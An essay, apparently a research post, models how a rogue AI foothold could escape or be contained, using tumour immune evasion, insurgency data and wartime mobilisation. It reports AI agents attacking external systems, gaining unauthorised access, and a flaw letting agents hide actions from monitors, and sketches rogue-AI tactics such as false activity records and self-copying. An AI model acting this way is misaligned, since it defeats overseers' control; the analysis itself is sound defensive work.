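With 1,000 copies, one change per copy per month and a chance of one in 100,000, the average wait is 100 months, or just over eight years. With 100 copies it is 83 years. So defenders who cannot eliminate a foothold still gain a lot by keeping it very small. The formula also helps explain why many dormant tumours may never escape, since cells that rarely divide have few chances to change. Nobody knows how many do escape, because doctors usually discover a cancer only after the immune system has failed to contain it. *Cancer immunoediting in the melanoma tumor microenvironment* (2026) warns that the cells of a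 tumour in equilibrium may still be dividing and dying at equal rates.

A rogue AI could change much faster than a tumour, whose mutations are random, because it could test ways of hiding against its opponents' detection software. But exact copies of a model's weights do not mutate, so a weakness found in one copy could expose them all.

Defenders can also look for missing signals. None of the 36 lung tumours had lost the HLA genes from both parents. McGranahan and colleagues suggest that this is because other immune cells, natural killer cells, attack cells that display no HLA. A tumour cell that has lost the HLA genes from only one parent can avoid both natural killer cells and the T cells that would attack it if it displayed too much. Similarly, a data centre could investigate servers that stop sending activity records as well as those whose records look suspicious, but a rogue AI that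 sent plausible false records would pass both checks.

### Restoring control

Escape is sometimes reversible. T cells carry molecules that act as brakes, stopping them from attacking healthy tissue, and many tumours exploit these brakes. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block the brakes. Schreiber and colleagues cite a trial in which one such drug gave about a third of patients with advanced melanoma a significant survival benefit. *Successful Treatment and Five Years of Disease-free Survival* (Singh, Pandey and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient who received the checkpoint inhibitor ipilimumab for melanoma that had come from an organ donor. The patient was still free of the disease five years later.

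Treatment can also restart the selection. Over 28 months, doctors followed the separate tumours of one melanoma patient who was taking a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from suppressing T cells. Some tumours disappeared, some stopped growing and others continued to grow, so all three phases occurred in one person. *Cancer therapy resistance converges on immune evasion* (2026) explains that tumours can become resistant by ceasing to respond to interferon gamma, or by losing a protein that HLA molecules need to reach the cell surface. If T cells have nothing to recognise on the tumour, the drug does little good.

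Strengthening the immune response can also harm the patient, because T cells freed from their normal checks may attack healthy organs, sometimes fatally. Similar damage can occur without treatment. Some tumours produce proteins that normally occur only in nerve cells, and an immune response against the tumour then harms the patient's nervous system, often before anyone has found the cancer. The harm from false alarms would likewise limit how aggressively a majority could search for rogue AI.

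## Why most small insurgencies die and some win

Historians rarely learn of rebellions that governments stop in the first few weeks. Studies of civil war therefore mostly cover groups that grew large enough to be counted, which makes small groups look stronger than they are.

The problem affects one of the largest comparisons, Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies for the RAND Corporation. Most of its cases come from a dataset that includes only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people, with an average of at least 100 a year. Governments had won 28 of the 89 and lost 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on. Insurgents who started small or unorganised won 17 of the 36 conflicts that had a clear winner, while those who started large or organised won nine of 18. Starting size seems to make no difference, but groups that collapsed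 early are missing from the sample. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that this may skew their results.

### Uganda's forgotten rebels

For *How Rebellion Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis (2012) studied every rebel group formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that failed too early to enter the historical record. Uganda's broad amnesty law helped, because former rebels could talk about what they had done. *Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman, 2020), citing a talk by Lewis, reports that 12 of the 16 groups failed early and only four became "viable", meaning that they could threaten the government's authority. To count as viable, a group had to keep a base with at least 100 troops inside the country for three months.

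With only sixteen groups, the 95% interval for the proportion that became viable is wide, from about 7% to 52%. If a quarter of new groups become viable, and insurgents who start small then win 17 of every 42 conflicts that end (counting the mixed outcomes), a new group has about a 10% chance of winning. The true figure is probably lower, since a group can hold a camp for three months without fighting a war that kills 1,000 people.

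Lewis argues that a new rebel group's main problem is secrecy, whereas many theories focus on motivation, because each person would rather let others take the risk. A new group is so small that the government could easily destroy it, but only if somebody reveals where it is. Civilians who live nearby are the most likely to know, and they decide whether to inform largely based on what other civilians tell them. According to Merriman, Lewis found that ethnic kinship networks help new groups grow. *A Theory of Rebel Group Formation* (2020), a chapter of Lewis's later book, adds that new rebels use early attacks to get civilians to keep their secrets.

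Rebel groups form often in weak states, which hardly monitor their territory outside the capital. Lewis concludes that good domestic intelligence can deter new groups by giving the state access to local gossip. In the formula for the latest successful response, such intelligence corresponds to $k$, the amount that each mobilised unit can remove. A government with 50,000 soldiers has far more than it needs to defeat 20 rebels, so the number of soldiers matters much less than whether anyone tells them where the rebels are.

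The review *Janet I. Lewis, How Insurgency Begins* applies the book's argument to Nigeria's Boko Haram and the jihadists of Mozambique, which weak states failed to stop in their formative stages. Researchers who date such insurgencies from the first widespread violence place their start too late and underestimate how long states took to detect them.

### Sanctuary and sponsors

Among insurgencies large enough to be counted, those with foreign help did much better than those without it. The table uses Connable and Libicki's totals, which differ slightly from some figures in their text. It leaves out conflicts that were unfinished or had mixed outcomes. "Sanctuary" mainly means a refuge in a neighbouring country.

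| Insurgents' situation | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| host country gave sanctuary willingly or tolerated them | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| host country could not keep them out | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| no sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| a foreign state supported them throughout | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| a foreign state supported them, then stopped | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| support only from non-state groups | 4 | 5 | 44% |
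| no outside support | 1 | 12 | 8% |

A second RAND team, Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), reached a similar conclusion about supplies in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*. They found that the balance of good and bad government practices separated government wins from losses in all 30 cases. The best single predictor of a government victory was its ability to cut off the insurgents' new recruits, equipment and money. Repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the war. Governments that began badly could still recover.

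*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) extended the work to 71 cases, which it describes as every insurgency that ended between 1944 and 2010. Foreign troops did not give governments the advantage that foreign sponsors seem to give insurgents. Governments won 14 of the 28 conflicts in which foreign troops fought for them, about the same rate as without such help, according to The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*.

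### Cause or association

These comparisons cannot show that sanctuary and sponsors cause victory. Foreign states may back insurgents who already look likely to win and drop those who don't. Sanctuary and state support also tend to occur together. Insurgents whose hosts merely failed to keep them out did no better than average, so Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary may matter less for the safety it provides than as a sign that a state is helping in other ways. In a statistical model of the 73 finished conflicts, state support was clearly associated with insurgent success after controlling for ten other variables, while sanctuary narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

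Another difficulty is having many variables and few cases. According to an article that summarises the 71-case study, also called *Paths to Victory*, researchers coded nearly 300 factors for each conflict. If none had any effect, about 15 would still appear significant at the 5% level by chance. A score that perfectly separates past wins from losses may also do worse on new conflicts, because its designers already knew how the old ones had ended.

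Connable and Libicki's model has since proved wrong about Afghanistan. It suggested that governments would win 14 of the 16 unfinished conflicts and have to accept mixed outcomes in the other two. In Afghanistan, one of the 16, the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as the American-backed government collapsed.

Greece offers better evidence that losing a sponsor causes insurgencies to fail, because the sponsor withdrew for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. Communist insurgents there relied on bases and supplies in Yugoslavia. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border because the Greek communists had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with him. The insurgency was over by the end of the year. But the insurgents' change in tactics may also have contributed to their defeat. They had recently begun to hold ground in conventional battles, where an improved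 army of nearly 200,000 could use its numbers against about 20,000 fighters.

### Cuba, 1956–1959

Fidel Castro's rebellion nearly failed in its first week. He landed in eastern Cuba on 2 December 1956 with 81 followers. Three days later the army surprised them and killed, captured or scattered most of the force. Connable and Libicki say Castro and Che Guevara started with 11 men. In other accounts, up to about 20 rebels regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains.

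Castro had no friendly state across a land border. His group survived because peasants hid and guided it, many of them linked to the family network of Crescencio Pérez, a local patriarch. This fits Lewis's account of kinship and secrecy. It also helped that the government relaxed its search after reports that Castro was dead. One peasant guide, Eutimio Guerra, betrayed the rebels' camps to the army, and they escaped the resulting attacks partly by luck.

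Castro's first large group of recruits came from the cities. In March 1957 an underground network in Santiago, led by Frank País, sent about 50 men to the mountains, which more than doubled his force. The network also supplied weapons and money. By the summer of 1958 Castro had roughly 300 fighters. If he began with 20, his force doubled about every four and a half months.

Cuba's dictator, Fulgencio Batista, then sent some 10,000 soldiers into the mountains, perhaps a quarter of his army. Many were raw recruits, and the offensive failed. The United States had already stopped selling him arms in March. Officers began to defect, which Connable and Libicki treat as the sign that the war had turned in the rebels' favor. The rebels grew to perhaps 3,000 by the end of the year, doubling about every two months. Batista fled on 1 January 1959, although his army still greatly outnumbered the rebels.

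Batista's weakness therefore decided much of the outcome, but the rebels had added to that weakness by surviving his offensive and capturing his weapons. They grew faster as his army collapsed, so a growth rate measured in early 1958 would have been far too low for the second half of the year.

Guevara tried the same method in Bolivia, starting in November 1966 with about 50 fighters, at least twice as many as Castro had after the landing. The local peasants did not join, and Bolivia's communist party withheld its help, so no city network sent reinforcements. Deserters told the army about the rebels in March 1967. In August a farmer led part of the group into an ambush that killed most of them. American-trained Bolivian soldiers captured Guevara on 8 October and shot him the next day. We cannot tell from two cases which difference mattered most, but Guevara's larger starting force did not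 make up for informers and a lack of recruits.

### Syria, 2011–2024

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad, also began with a handful of men. Its future leader, Abu Mohammed al-Jolani, crossed with them from Iraq into Syria in 2011 to set up a branch of an Iraqi jihadist group. He had that group's money and could draw on its experienced fighters, so he started with more resources than that small number suggests. Syria was already in revolt, and within about two years he commanded thousands of fighters.

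Jolani later broke with his Iraqi sponsors and then with al-Qaeda. In 2017 his organisation merged with several others to form HTS, and by early 2019 it controlled most of Idlib, a province on the Turkish border. Turkey officially considered HTS a terrorist organisation, but its troops in Idlib shielded the area because it did not want another wave of refugees. When Assad's army advanced with Russian air support in early 2020, Turkey fought back. After a ceasefire that March, the front stayed almost unchanged for more than four years.

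Behind that front, HTS collected taxes, profited from cross-border trade and opened a military college. It could recruit from about three million people in the area, many of whom had fled there from Assad's forces. It probably had a little over 10,000 fighters, though allied groups joined its last campaign.

That campaign began on 27 November 2024. The rebels held most of Aleppo, one of Syria's largest cities, within three days, and entered Damascus on 8 December. Assad's soldiers were poorly paid, and many went home. He ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but fled the country four days later. His allies could not rescue him again, because Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

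The defender's collapse seems to have mattered even more here than in Cuba. In early 2020 the same government, with effective allies, was driving HTS back. Over the next four years HTS became better trained and armed, but it gained almost no territory until its opponent stopped fighting.

An observer who tracked only the size of HTS's territory would have missed the danger. Under capacity-limited containment, a foothold can escape at a smaller size if the defender weakens. In the earlier example, a majority that mobilised 1% of its resources could contain a foothold of up to about 1.4% of the majority's size. If half of the mobilised people and systems stop working, the limit falls to about 0.7%. A foothold of 1%, which the majority had been able to shrink, would then escape without having grown.

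### What a rogue AI would need

A rogue AI would have sanctuary wherever the majority could not or would not switch it off, even after finding it. A government might refuse foreign requests to seize the AI's servers, or tolerate the AI because removing it looked too damaging, as Turkey tolerated HTS.

A rogue AI's sponsor might be a state that supplied processors in return for hacking or research. The figures on withdrawn support suggest that the majority should pressure such a sponsor as well as hunt for the AI. Sponsors are often unreliable. According to Connable and Libicki, the Angolan rebel group UNITA had help from a dozen governments, none of which fully committed, and it lost. But a state that ended its support for a rogue AI could not take back copies of the weights that the AI had already sent elsewhere.

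The AI's recruits could be new copies of itself, other AI agents or human helpers. Castro waited more than three months for his first 50 reinforcements, who then needed weapons and training. An AI system with spare processors could start 50 fully trained copies within minutes, so hardware would limit its growth more than recruitment would.

Copies might also be less likely to desert or inform. Colombia's government reported that membership of the FARC, the country's largest insurgent group, fell from 17,000 to 8,000 between 2001 and 2007, and many fighters turned themselves in. None of OpenAI's agents alerted a human during the July attack. The majority would then have to rely on tips from outsiders, such as hosting companies and banks. These outsiders would have the same role as Lewis's civilians, though most have no loyalty to the AI and little reason to keep its secrets.

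Removing a leader would probably help the majority less than it seems to have helped governments, because a rogue AI could replace a lost coordinator with another copy. Governments that killed or captured a dominant military leader won eight of the 11 conflicts in Connable and Libicki's data that had a clear winner. Those that faced such a leader and did not remove him won only six of 21.

Many insurgents have an advantage that a rogue AI would lack, because they fight for aims that much of the population shares, such as independence or the removal of a dictator. When Batista and Assad fell, the rebels could take over working ministries and govern in the open. Few people would knowingly accept a rogue AI as their government, so it would have to rule by force or keep hiding behind human institutions.

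The aligned majority also consists of many states, so the collapse of one government would not give a rogue AI a victory like the one HTS won in Damascus. The collapse could still give the AI a sanctuary, especially if the failed state had large data centres and its neighbours hesitated to destroy them or cut their power.

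## How much defenders mobilise in peace and war

Batista sent perhaps a quarter of his army against Castro. An aligned majority would probably start with a much smaller fraction of its resources.

Suppose the majority holds 99.9% of the world's resources and the rogue AI holds 0.1%, a ratio of 999 to one. If the majority uses only 0.2% of its resources to find and remove the foothold, while the rogue AI uses everything it has to survive and grow, the majority commits only about twice as much as the rogue AI does.

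That comparison assumes that a unit of resources is worth the same to both sides and that neither side wastes any. A rogue AI that used half its resources for hiding would be outmatched four to one. But security teams spend most of their time on ordinary criminals. If only a hundredth of the majority's 0.2% went into hunting this foothold, the rogue AI would have fifty times its hunters' resources. The comparison also ignores defences that take almost no resources to maintain, such as a patch that somebody installed years ago.

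Even a two-to-one advantage may not last. If the foothold doubles every month and each mobilised unit can remove one rogue unit a month, the majority can contain a foothold of up to about 0.29% of its own size. At that rate, a foothold that starts at 0.1% passes the limit in about six and a half weeks.

### Peacetime spending

The 0.2% figure is close to the share of world output spent on computer security. The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast security spending of $213 billion for 2025. World output that year was $118 trillion, according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so security took about 0.18% of it. Security was about 4% of world spending on information technology, which was roughly $5.5 trillion.

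Gartner's total mainly covers products and services that organisations buy, so adding the salaries of their own security staff would raise it. But much of the money would be hard to redirect to hunting a rogue AI. A hospital's firewall, for example, protects the hospital but does nothing to find rogue servers elsewhere. Security spending also grows slowly. Software Strategies Blog reports a later Gartner forecast of 11.6% growth in 2027. At that rate, spending would double in a little over six years.

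Military spending is more than 13 times as large. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that it totalled $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output. Russia, in its fourth year of full-scale war against Ukraine, spent 7.5% of its output. Armed forces could destroy a data centre if they knew where it was, and their intelligence agencies could help to find it, but most of their people and equipment would be useless against copies of an AI spread across rented servers.

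### The American war economy

Countries can mobilise far more in war than in peace. The table shows US defence spending and military aircraft production during the Second World War.

| Year | Defence spending as a share of US output | Military aircraft built |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 1% | 2,000 |
| 1940 | about 2% | 6,000 |
| 1941 | about 11% | 19,000 |
| 1942 | about 31% | 48,000 |
| 1943 | about 40% | 86,000 |
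| 1944 | about 40% | 96,000 |

Most of the rise in 1941 came before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The fall of France in June 1940 had already persuaded Congress to pay for rearmament, so a country can mobilise before anyone attacks it. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars within three months of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Turning money into weapons took longer. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, and factories first built that many in 1943. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed its first bomber there in the autumn of 1942 and reached one an hour only in 1944. The United States also had advantages that an aligned majority might lack, including idle factories, millions of unemployed workers and two oceans between it and its enemies.

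Ukraine mobilised faster because Russia's 2022 invasion forced it to. Its military spending rose from about 3% of output in 2021 to about a third in 2022. That share rose partly because Ukraine's economy collapsed, and many of its weapons came from abroad.

### How much a growing response helps

The formula for the latest successful response treats the mobilised fraction as constant. Suppose instead that it starts at $m_0$ and then grows at rate $\mu$, while the foothold would grow at the faster rate $g$ if nobody removed any of it. The majority, with total resources $A$, can still contain the foothold if its size $X$ when the response begins satisfies

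$$X < \frac{k\,m_0\,A}{g-\mu}$$

where $k$ is again the amount that each mobilised unit can remove per month. With a constant response, the denominator would be just $g$.

Between 1940 and 1941 the American defence share doubled about every five months. Against a foothold that doubles monthly, a response growing at that pace can start only ten days later than one that never grows and still contain it. Ukraine's share doubled about every three and a half months in 2022, a pace that would allow a delay of about two weeks. If the foothold doubles every three months, the American pace allows four extra months. If it doubles every six months, a response at the American pace grows faster than the foothold and will eventually overtake it, unless the majority first runs out of resources to mobilise.

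Peacetime figures therefore greatly understate the defence against a threat that grows slowly, but they are nearly right for one that doubles every month, unless defenders can mobilise much faster than the United States did.

### What AI developers did in 2026

Software companies can mobilise faster than aircraft factories because they can stop a program in minutes and give an engineer new work the same day. The table lists the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026. In it, "reinforcement learning" means training by trial and reward, and "pretraining" means the long first stage of building a model.

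| Step | Size or length | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | about 150 people, from April | most teams had finished by early summer |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks | resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | resumed |
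| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | several weeks | most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks | still delayed, until January |

Anthropic's transfer of engineers is the easiest step to express as a share of staff mobilised. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If its workforce grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 3,400 employees in April 2026, and the 150 engineers it moved were between 4% and 5% of them. Some researchers moved too, so the full share was higher.

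Anthropic made the transfer in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. This is good evidence that a single company can mobilise before a disaster. But the effort largely missed tests run by outside firms, and at the end of July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. A majority could similarly mobilise a large fraction of its resources and still search in the wrong place.

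OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was quick but partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. OpenAI then let each kind of work restart once that work met new security rules. Smaller-scale training continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, just under a fifth of the time from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, to the end of November.

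The new monitoring may matter more, because it continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a hundred times the 0.2% in the opening example. But it covers only OpenAI's own models and would not help find a copy running elsewhere.

Outside checks give mixed evidence of how well these defences work. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) says that OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

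Pausing training can prevent new escapes and free people and processors for other work, but it does not shrink a foothold that is already outside the company. Anthropic's delay helped it move more staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that more than 100 staff moved, which would be about 2% of the company's September workforce.

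A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause really delayed Anthropic much, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that if such a publicly announced pause were fake, a whistleblower would probably come forward. Neither had inside evidence, but rivals are unlikely to follow suit if outsiders cannot check that a mobilisation is real.

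### What governments did

Governments acted more slowly and mostly without imposing requirements. On 25 September, 67 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside checks. A foothold that doubled every month would have grown more than fourfold before the first of these steps.

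*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November that binding rules in the United States had come mainly from the states. Washington was still arguing over whether federal law should override them. The incident channel could speed up detection if both countries used it honestly, and the accord could make escapes rarer, but neither adds many people or computers to the search for an AI that has already escaped.

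### Free-riding and rivalry

A rogue AI threatens everyone, but whoever removes it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose each dollar spent on the search prevents $10 of damage, spread across the world in proportion to output. A country with a quarter of world output gains $2.50 for each dollar it spends, so it has reason to pay, but a country with 2% gains only 20 cents and does better by leaving the work to others. If every country reasons this way, those with less than a tenth of world output contribute nothing, even though the world as a whole would gain from their spending.

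In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning to explain why large members of NATO carried a disproportionate share of its costs. In 2014 NATO members whose military spending was below 2% of output agreed to move towards that level within ten years. Germany's spending passed 2% in 2025, for the first time since 1990, according to European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026). By then, more than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 22 of the 29 European members had reached 2%.

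Free-riding can decrease when the largest contributor does less. According to SIPRI, US military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, while Europe's rose by 14%. The war in Ukraine also pushed European spending up, so it is unclear how much of the increase was a response to the United States. Still, the increase shows that allies can raise their contributions substantially in a year once they feel exposed.

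AI companies have another reason to hold back, because a company that moves people from research to security may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that training pauses could put it behind in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the same filing, interprets it to mean that the company will not slow the frontier of AI development on its own.

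In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive defends a middle course (Amodei, 2026). He calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals continued. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

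Amodei argues that competition can also spread good safety practices, because rival companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. That may work over years of hiring, but it is too slow to help in an emergency.

### A threat that grows within months

A visible threat can lead defenders to mobilise enormous resources quickly. The US defence share rose about fortyfold in four years, Ukraine's rose tenfold in one, and OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. But a rogue AI that stays hidden gives its opponents no visible attack to respond to. Even after they find it, they may disagree about how dangerous it is, or misjudge its growth as governments misjudged the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020.

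The earlier foothold, which starts at 0.01% of the majority's size and doubles every month, reaches 0.64% after six months. If the majority discovers it then, a response that uses 0.2% of the majority's resources is already too small to stop it. If the majority commits that 0.2% immediately, it has about seven weeks to raise the share to 1%. The United States took about a year to make a similar fivefold increase in 1940–41, and at that pace the majority would lose.

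An AI developer could probably manage such an increase inside its own data centres, where it can reassign staff and processors without asking anyone. The evidence that defenders elsewhere could do the same is much weaker. By late October, three months after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by those agents. The organisations would still have had to check their own systems.

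Against a threat this fast, the majority would have to rely on defences it had already prepared. It would need teams that knew how to search for rogue AI, processors those teams could take over from other work, and officials with the authority to switch off servers in other companies and countries. Building factories or negotiating a treaty after discovering the foothold could help only if the foothold took at least several months to double.
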